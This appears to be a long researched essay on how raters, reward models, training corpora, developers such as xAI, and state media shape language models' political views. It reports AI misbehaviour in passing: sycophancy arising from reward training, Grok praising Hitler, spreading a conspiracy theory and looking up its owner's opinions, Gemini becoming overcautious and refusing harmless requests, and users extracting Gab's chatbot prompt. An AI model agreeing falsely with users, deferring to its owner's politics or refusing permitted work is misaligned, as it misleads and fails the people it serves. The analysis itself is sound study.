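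*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of whose opinions result from human selection. The researchers asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

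| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model matched every one of these groups less well, but its match with liberals and the well-off fell least. The match fell across all groups because, on most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of the probability on one option, such as approving of Joe Biden, whereas real groups of liberals disagree among themselves. The formula predicts this kind of collapse when the penalty is weak, though the two models may differ in more than their feedback training.

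OpenAI published the demographics of the raters for an earlier model, InstructGPT. They were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. These demographics fit the pattern, and people over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated answers for its commercial models. A feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, resembled the base models, so human feedback doesn't always cause this shift.

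### What happens when the raters change

In late 2023, Kirk's team studied raters directly by having 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rate the answers. The team didn't define a good answer for them, because it wanted to record disagreement instead of training it away. Up to four models answered each opening question in about 50 words, so that length would have little influence on the ratings.

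The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. The ranking also depended on the subject. One small open model did very well on controversial questions and much worse on everyday ones. Some of this variation is noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

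In a further experiment, closer to a developer's real decision, the team drew panels of participants, let each panel pick its favourite model, and checked how everybody else had rated that model. Small panels tended to choose worse than large ones, and panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that outsiders liked less. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels did. A developer who looked only at the average rating would therefore have preferred the white panels, even though their choices seemed worse for people who weren't white.

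No panel could have chosen a model that pleased everyone. The model that Americans chose most often was their favourite in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, and they were whiter, more Western and more educated than the world's population, so the study probably understates how much people disagree.

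### What reward models prefer

Newer studies examine reward models directly, which avoids the refusals and evasions of chatbots. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every option of 493 survey questions from Santurkar's collection and converted the scores into percentages. Elle found that the models' answers came closest to those of less educated people from the American South, nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues reported for OpenAI's feedback-trained models. The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so the result isn't peculiar to one model.

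The conversion may explain part of the conflict. A reward model that scores all options about equally will appear to hold evenly divided opinions, so it will seem closest to whichever group gave the most evenly divided answers. Its apparent match with southerners would then reflect those near-equal scores more than a preference for southern opinions.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) found a different set of preferences when it tested reward models with answers written to reflect different positions in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The models favoured secular values over traditional ones and self-expression over survival. They also preferred longer, colder prose that was harder to read. When one answer matched a user's values and another matched the user's preferred style, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style. Both studies of reward models found consistent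 preferences, but neither identifies a single group that holds them.

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the pretrained model it is built on rather than from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

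The difference held across the ten models. On average, the Gemma group's top ten answers included five words about relationships and none about individual achievement or independence. The Llama group averaged 3.7 and 2.3, respectively. The base models differed in the same way before any post-training. When Christian's team trained its own reward models with identical preference data and settings, the difference proved "surprisingly durable".

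One-word answers are a narrow test, and the effect was of medium size. But the result means that even if a developer hires perfectly representative raters, the reward model will still get some of its values from its base model's training corpus. A reward model is itself a language model, and a limited number of comparisons can't overwrite everything it learned in pretraining.

### When raters reward agreement

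Raters can also prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Reward training can therefore unintentionally produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Suppose a user states a false belief, and in 55% of comparisons raters prefer the answer that agrees with it, because it is more pleasant to read or because they share the belief. If the starting model agreed half the time, then with β = 0.1 the trained model will agree 88% of the time. Training on preferences removes the misconception in Rafailov's example only if most raters recognize it as one.

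Participants in Kirk's study gave lower ratings to answers in which a model said that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions, and even lower ratings to refusals. These features explained little of the variation in ratings, but a trainer who rewarded the higher-rated answers would push the model towards offering opinions.

### Rewarding only what is true

A trainer could try to keep raters' tastes out of a model by rewarding true statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this leads to political neutrality. They first checked three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data, and all three gave higher scores to left-wing statements. This is unsurprising, given that most of the political texts in Olmo 3's preference data lean left.

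They then trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of the open base model Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and four sets of facts: claims drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and simple facts written by other models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair giving a left-wing and a right-wing view of the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

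Political material hidden in the facts can't explain much, because the team found it in only about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training.

The cause could instead be style, if false statements and right-wing ones shared certain words, such as "not". To check, the team trained a much simpler program that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by other models, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so wording probably explains that result. On the other three sets, its leaning was not clearly related to theirs.

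The results by topic give little support to another possible explanation, that left-wing statements are true more often. If that were the main reason, the left-wing lean should be especially strong on climate change, where the scientific evidence is clearest, but climate change didn't stand out in the truth-trained models. These models leaned furthest left on labour unions, and they favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty. Many of the statements are also judgments that facts can't settle, such as one that parents should be free to choose a school that shares their values.

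Pythia may have acquired the lean in pretraining. It was trained on The Pile, in which left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, and it may have come to associate the language of reliable sources with left-wing positions. Christian's results make this explanation plausible, but the experiment can't test it because all the truth-trained models were built on Pythia.

The political statements may also be flawed, because GPT-3.5 wrote them. In one pair, the left-wing statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-wing one is that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that has learned to favour bland, textbook-like sentences might score the first higher regardless of its politics. Another model gave the left-wing statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-wing ones only 0.65 of being conservative. Some of the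 right-wing statements may reflect how a left-leaning model portrays conservative opinion.

Fulay and colleagues don't determine the cause. The last two explanations seem the most promising, and researchers could test both by repeating the experiment with base models trained on different corpora and with statements written by committed partisans. Until someone runs those tests, the study is good evidence that rewarding truth doesn't guarantee a neutral score on a political test, but weak evidence about which side is right more often.

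### Selecting outputs without training

People can also shape what a model appears to say by choosing which of its outputs to publish. On 8 September 2020, *The Guardian* ran an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3 had written eight essays. In a note quoted in a post on the Humanist discussion list, the editors explained that they had picked the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of them. In *California Magazine*, Laura Smith quotes Liam Porr, the Berkeley student who gave GPT-3 its prompts, as confirming that all the content came from the model's outputs, "but not verbatim".

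The Next Web (2020) objected that readers couldn't tell how much of the Guardian's essay was GPT-3's work, because the newspaper hadn't disclosed its edits or the full originals. In Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece*, the editor replied that the newspaper had treated GPT-3 as it treats human writers, and that the essay represented the best the model could do.

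The comparison with human writers is weaker than it sounds, because a columnist normally submits one article and can object to the cuts, whereas the *Guardian* editors had eight essays to choose from. If GPT-3 wrote something menacing in one essay out of ten, a set of eight would include at least one menacing passage 57% of the time, and an editor who found it striking could print it. If half of all essays had some quality the editor wanted, at least one of the eight would have it 99.6% of the time. That is a stronger tilt than the 98% in the rating example, and it requires no access to the model's parameters. The essay may well have represented GPT-3's best writing, as the editor said, but readers could easily have mistaken it for GPT-3's usual writing.

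Human selection of outputs changes a model only if the chosen outputs return to it as training text. A trainer can do this deliberately by having a model write many answers and fine-tuning it on the favourites. It can also happen by accident when a crawler collects a published essay for a later corpus, which will then include the passages the editors liked but not those they cut.

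## What have developers done to steer their models?

Most developers say little about how they steer their models. The best-documented case is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, because its owner, Elon Musk, announces many of his intentions on X, his social network. Grok replies in public when X users tag it in a post, so people can see a change in its answers within hours.

Musk has promoted Grok as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke", but according to *How Chatbots became Political*, Rozado's tests placed an early version among mainstream Democrats and found it more liberal than the median model. xAI has since tried to change Grok through its system prompt and reportedly through its human raters, and Musk has announced plans to change its training texts. Looking things up while answering has also affected Grok's politics, though perhaps not by design.

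### Grok's system prompt

Rewriting the system prompt is the quickest and cheapest way to steer a chatbot. The table lists the main changes to Grok's prompt in 2025, as described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

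| Date | Change to the prompt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that call Musk or Donald Trump spreaders of misinformation | xAI reversed the change and called it unauthorised |
| May | A warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated this false conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations until xAI disabled the instruction |
| By 6 July | Do not avoid politically incorrect claims | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler"; xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction |
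| 11 July | Do not blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media | Grok's answers moved further right |
| 15 July | Politically incorrect claims allowed again | xAI had restored an earlier prompt |

The February and May changes were both edits to a text file, and they altered what Grok told the public. xAI says an employee acting alone made the February change, and The Decoder reports the same about the May change.

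xAI traced the July posts by removing lines from the prompt and checking whether the behaviour stopped. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Grok's account posted, which blamed three lines. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The other two had no political content. They told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Together, the explanation went, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. Musk gave a similar account, which PC Gamer quotes, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

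The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that the prompt was the whole cause, because he was confident that a similar line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model, perhaps causing the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues discovered. The two accounts are compatible, since xAI's test can show that Grok would not have behaved this way without those lines, but not that they would have had the same effect on another model. According to all the reports thezvi had seen, Grok behaved normally in its private window, which supports xAI's view that the instructions for public replies were at least necessary.

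These changes were accidents, or at least went further than xAI wanted, but others had the effect Musk intended. In an exchange reported in WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

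The *New York Times* tested successive versions of Grok's system prompt by asking the model 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

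By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. However, FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper as finding that answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. Since at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, the net movement may have been as small as seven questions, although this count ignores how far each answer moved.

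This mixed result makes sense because a prompt telling a model to be politically incorrect doesn't give it a position on abortion. The model has to infer one from what it learned in training, and that position may not be the one the developer intended.

The *Times* also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The two versions probably used the same underlying model. If so, only the system prompt differed, and the gap between their answers is good evidence that xAI's instructions caused much of the slant in public Grok.

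### The sources Grok looks up

Grok also searches the web and X while answering, and the sources it finds can affect the political slant of its answers. In July 2025, when a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation. Fortune (2025) linked this answer to a new instruction to assume that some media information is biased. But thezvi pointed out that Grok may have found one partisan source and relied on it, in which case nobody had chosen the slant.

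Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI explained, in a statement quoted in a second post by Willison (2025), that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. A model can therefore follow its owner's politics without being instructed to, because it can identify its owner.

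The same post describes a feedback loop that began with the July incident. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI had withdrawn the instruction that led to Grok's original posts, but Grok could still find traces of them online.

### Instructions to human tutors

xAI employs people it calls tutors, who write and rate answers. In February 2025, Business Insider reported, from internal documents and interviews with workers, that xAI's guidelines told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. Some of the workers thought the training favoured right-wing views.

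Nobody outside xAI knows how much these guidelines changed Grok. The company has not published its preference data, so outsiders can't compare ratings made with and without the guidelines. The effect could be large, since reward training can magnify a small shift in ratings. According to *xAI (company)*, xAI laid off 500 annotation workers in September 2025 from what had been its largest division. It still uses tutors, and it lists conversations they produced with the help of earlier Grok models among the training data for its 2026 models.

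### The plan to rewrite the corpus

Musk also planned to change the texts that Grok is trained on. In June 2025, he asked X users to post "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant statements that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". He said that the next version of Grok would first rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage".

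He described the procedure in more detail on the All-In podcast that September. According to his remarks, reproduced in Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, Grok takes a page from Wikipedia, a book or a website, identifies what is true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrites the page accordingly.

The plan is circular. Grok can evaluate a page only against what it learned from the old corpus or can look up, so on most questions it will probably reproduce the views that Musk wants to correct. To change them, somebody has to tell Grok which views are wrong, and that person's opinions then determine what the new corpus says.

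There is still no public evidence that xAI has carried out the plan. Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, too soon after the announcement for a complete rewrite, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI did not disclose the model's training datasets. In December 2025, xAI sued to overturn a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

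The most informative document is the *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI, as the company is now called. The company updated it in August 2026 to cover Grok 4.6. The summary lists publicly available internet data as the primary source for Grok 4.5 and puts the text corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens. It also reports synthetic data from Grok 4.3 and other models, meant for areas where specialised training data is scarce. It doesn't mention a rewritten corpus or Grokipedia.

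That silence is inconclusive, because the summary's categories are so broad that "synthetic data" could include rewritten web pages. But if SpacexAI had replaced most of its corpus with rewritten text, it would be odd to describe the primary source as the public internet. Most likely, some of Grok's training text is synthetic, as it is for many models, and the wholesale replacement Musk announced hasn't happened.

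According to *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026), Musk told SpaceX employees in August 2026 that Grok would also train on the "sum total" of the company's information. He said they would be like parents to the model, which would inherit their "thoughts and ideas and beliefs". The company has not specified which data it will use. Engineering documents seem unlikely to contain much politics, but staff messages might.

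### Grokipedia

Part of the rewriting is public. During the September 2025 conversation on All-In, the White House adviser David Sacks suggested publishing Grok's corrected knowledge as an encyclopedia, according to Wikipedia. xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it now has more than six million. Researchers can compare its articles with Wikipedia's on the same subjects to see what Grok changes when it corrects a text.

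For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles. They split each article into 250-token passages, converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored its similarity to the matching Wikipedia passage, with 1 meaning identical. Just over half of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These averaged 0.90, while the rest averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one about an Indian power station that reproduced a grammatical mistake from Wikipedia.

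xAI's rewriting was selective. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles, and their average similarity was only 0.73. Politics may not be the only reason. Grokipedia also rewrote Wikipedia's highest-rated articles more than its short ones, and controversial subjects tend to have long, well-developed articles.

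Individual articles show the direction of the changes more clearly. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States begins with the history of partisan newspapers, whereas Grokipedia's begins with a "left-liberal slant" in the mainstream media. Grokipedia's article on the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, prominently features criticism of his record on child sexual exploitation cases as a prosecutor, which Musk has also criticized. Triedman and Mantzarlis say that their examples are too few to prove a general pattern, although the comparison of American politicians' biographies described earlier is consistent with them.

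Grokipedia's sources also differ from Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sites they consider unreliable and have blacklisted the worst. Blacklisted sites were cited in 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles, 5.5% of Grokipedia's, and 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

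The ninefold difference overstates how much worse Grokipedia is at choosing sources, because its articles had nearly twice as many citations in total. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sites were a little under four times as common. Using Wikipedia's own list to judge its rival is also hardly neutral, and one of the two researchers works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation. But independent ratings of news sites gave a similar result. The lowest-rated sites made up three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's, though still only 0.03%.

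Grokipedia also linked to 1,050 conversations between X users and Grok. One is cited for a statement about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, and it begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's reply ended with a caveat that some of the dirt was speculative. Anyone who can get Grok to make a claim in public may be able to get that claim into Grokipedia, and from there into any model trained on Grokipedia.

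*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited articles in September 2026 and found that academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and about 10% of Grokipedia's. This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis's earlier finding of 19 academic sites among the hundred that Grokipedia cites most and only two among Wikipedia's top hundred. The likely reason for the difference is that Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, which don't count as academic sites. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each work rather than the site hosting it, so their figures are the better guide to how much scholarship each encyclopedia uses.

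In the sample, news reports also made up a smaller share of sources in Grokipedia (30.9%) than in Wikipedia (43.5%). The share of publications by campaign groups and think tanks was 2.7 times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share of posts by private individuals was 4.9 times as high. These categories describe who produced a source, not whether it is accurate. But a corpus that draws on think tanks instead of scholars contains more text by people who want to change policy.

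Grokipedia may have stalled. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April 2026 and found no change in the text of any of them. By August, more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review, including one noting that SpaceX had gone public. Until the apparent halt in April, Grok had both proposed and approved most of the changes, as CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports.

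Other chatbots already retrieve Grokipedia, whether or not Grok trains on it, so one developer's rewriting reaches its competitors' users. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

### Models built on partisan or fringe texts

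xAI built Grok as a general chatbot and then tried to adjust its politics. Other people have started from an existing model and trained it on texts they chose for their viewpoint.

One crude example is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, created in 2022 by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. He then let the model post tens of thousands of messages on the board, where it convincingly reproduced the racism and abuse in its training data. The model-sharing site Hugging Face later blocked access to GPT-4chan.

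Kilcher also reported that GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many of them about popular misconceptions. The claim is accurate, but the result is more a warning about the test than evidence that training on 4chan makes a model honest. In the multiple-choice form, the model writes nothing, and its score depends only on which of the listed answers it gives the highest probability. Both models scored close to chance on this measure. Many of the questions were also chosen because an earlier model, GPT-3, got them wrong by repeating what people commonly say. Training on text from a board where users habitually contradict common opinion might make a model less likely to give those wrong answers, even if it taught the model no facts.

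In 2023, Rozado built RightWingGPT to demonstrate political steering. He fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on right-leaning answers for less than $300, and the model then scored on the right in political orientation tests. He later concluded that moving a model's politics takes only modest computing power and "a low volume of customized training data" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). He measured this mainly with political tests, which can miss how a model handles other tasks.

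Mike Adams, the founder of the anti-vaccine site Natural News, has released two models, Neo-LLM and Enoch, as alternatives to mainstream chatbots. According to the Australian news outlet Crikey, their training data included more than 100,000 Natural News articles. At 1,000 tokens each, that would be about 100 million tokens, somewhat less than the Grokipedia text that removed the smaller Qwen3 model's lean, but still enough to have a noticeable effect. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the two models, so it is unknown how reliably they repeat the site's claims about vaccines.

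The social media company Gab steered its chatbot, Arya, at least partly through the system prompt. In 2024, users got Arya to print its instructions, which told it to treat climate change as a scam and the accepted history of the Holocaust as exaggerated. Gab now advertises a model "built with Christian values and conservative principles".

### Google's images of the past

Steering has also gone wrong in the other political direction. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and of America's founding fathers as people of various races. Within weeks of the feature's launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

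Google's intention was reasonable, because image models reproduce or exaggerate the proportions in their training pictures, where doctors and executives are disproportionately white men. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. A request for a German soldier in 1943, unlike a request for a doctor, mostly determines the person's race. Google also said the model had become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

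Google and xAI each gave a model a general tendency, which the model then applied in situations that nobody had checked. Google wanted Gemini's pictures to reflect today's population accurately, but Gemini also produced false pictures of the past. xAI's model, which was meant to be frank, praised Hitler. The errors in Gemini's pictures were easy to spot because most people know what Nazi soldiers looked like. An equally indiscriminate rule about how to describe a tax policy could go unnoticed for much longer.

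### Why "conservative" models still lean left

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* tested whether models marketed as conservative fit that description. The newspaper asked six models to answer political questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford in at most 30 words each (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

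| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers were still more common. By the *Post*'s count, Arya used left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones.

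The percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. If that was the number, Grok and Claude differ by one answer. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second point of view, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space to add context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. However, the *Post* asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable.

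The *Post* reached the models through their programming interfaces and supplied its own system prompt, which only set the length and style of the answers. The test therefore presumably also left out the instructions that shape Grok's replies on X, which are the tool xAI has used most visibly to steer the model, and perhaps Arya's instructions too. It shows how these models lean with little or no political prompting, and users of X or Gab may see more conservative answers. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

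If that is right, the trained models themselves still lean left on average after years of effort. Several causes probably contribute. The open corpora that researchers have examined contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and Grok's corpus also comes mainly from the public internet. According to *Musk says Grok trained on OpenAI data*, Musk admitted in court that xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, so any slant in OpenAI's answers could pass to Grok. Some of the test questions may also favour the left for reasons unrelated to the models, since The Decoder notes that certain right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

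A conservative model is still possible, since Rozado and *PoliTune* both shifted existing models cheaply. But moving a capable general model on every subject without damaging it seems hard. An engineer who posts as Roon, quoted by thezvi, argued that prompts can't easily overcome a worldview the model absorbed in training. He suggested writing "thousands of examples of tasteful responses to touchy questions" instead.

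Steering a model on a few subjects is easier than steering it on every subject, because the developer only has to write training examples for those few. On transgender rights, Grok gave the *Post* an exclusively right-leaning answer that matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone adjusted the model on that subject, though one answer can't establish that.

Gemini's result also suggests that developers can control a model's political answers. It presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Google says that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses. Balance may be easier to achieve than conservatism, because the model can draw on arguments from both sides in its training data. But an odd consequence of the policy was that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to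 conquer new territory for resources.

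## How do governments influence what models learn to say?

A government that controls a country's press controls much of what a crawler finds in that country's language, so it can influence a model without contacting the model's developer. State-controlled text can reach any model trained on the web, including those of foreign companies. A government can also give developers orders about which texts they may use and which answers their models must give or refuse. These orders bind only companies over which the government has some power, but they can be far more specific than influence through the press.

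### State media in an open corpus

The best evidence on the first route concerns China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies to argue that state-controlled media already affect commercial chatbots through their training data. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, then added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the doctrines of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call all this material state-coordinated media.

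The first study looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. A program compared documents by the five-word sequences they shared and counted a match when the overlap passed a threshold. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did. The program matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%.

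The higher figures matter more, because a model's answer about a leader depends mainly on the passages about that leader. Suppose 95% of state-coordinated pages about a leader praise them, and half of all other pages about the leader do. A model that matches the rate of praise in its training data would praise the leader 51% of the time if state-coordinated pages made up 1.64% of the pages about the leader, and 61% of the time if they made up 24%.

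Most of the matched pages share only some passages with state media, and many are jumbles of unrelated content. Only 12% of the matched pages came from a known government or news site, so a trainer who blocked every official site would still collect most of this wording.

In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, Waight and colleagues wrote that state-produced news was 41 times as common in a training corpus as Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts pages on any website that share wording with state media, but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they matched text for both sources, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

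OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could complete distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so their training data probably includes state media.

State media also have an advantage over commercial news sites, because a government that wants people to read its news doesn't charge for it. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, chatbots that search the web often send users to state outlets because many large Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers.

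### What censorship leaves out

Censorship also removes text, and missing text is harder to count. An earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), compared Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication, with the uncensored Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Baidu Baike requires editors to register their real names and lets them cite only government media on sensitive subjects. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests that ended in the Tiananmen Square massacre, the site returned an error.

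China's block on Wikipedia also reduces the number of people who read the Chinese-language edition, which leads fewer people to contribute to it, even outside China. By 2019, Baidu Baike, which is censored, had 16 times as many entries. Developers who need a lot of Chinese text therefore have a practical reason to train on Baidu Baike.

Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers. They trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, then measured whether the numbers for a concept's words were closer to those for favourable or unfavourable words. They took the favourable and unfavourable words from two lists, one of words from party propaganda, such as "stability" and "chaos", and the other a general dictionary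 of praise and criticism.

A negative number in the table means Baidu Baike's embeddings were less favourable than Wikipedia's. By convention, an effect of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Concept | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
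| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The last row is surprising because, measured by general words, Baidu Baike seems more favorable to dissidents than Wikipedia does. Yang and Roberts suggest that Baidu Baike, which is censored, contains too little about these people to give their names clear associations. Two-thirds of 18 such people had more links from Wikipedia pages than from Baidu Baike pages, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. Training on a censored corpus may therefore leave a model with almost no information about a dissident, rather than negative associations.

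The researchers also trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative. The programs used the same labelled examples and differed only in their embeddings. Overall accuracy was almost the same, 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed that the errors differed. One program using Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled as negative a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy.

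On freedom, democracy, elections and collective action, the gap between the two encyclopedias was smaller by half or more in the best type of program than in the simplest. On people the party praises, the gap was the same in all three types. Yang and Roberts say they can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias, since nobody knows what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain.

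### What scripted news does to a model

The third study by Waight's team tested cause and effect directly on Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
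- ordinary web documents from CulturaX of similar length, without any state-coordinated text.

They then fine-tuned every version on the same English examples so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a Llama model trained without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would rate the retrained model's answer as more favourable about half the time.

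After only 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80%. Scripted news raised the figure most, but all three kinds of text raised it above half, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The comparison with matched news is the most useful because it rules out the explanation that the model had merely read more about Chinese politics.

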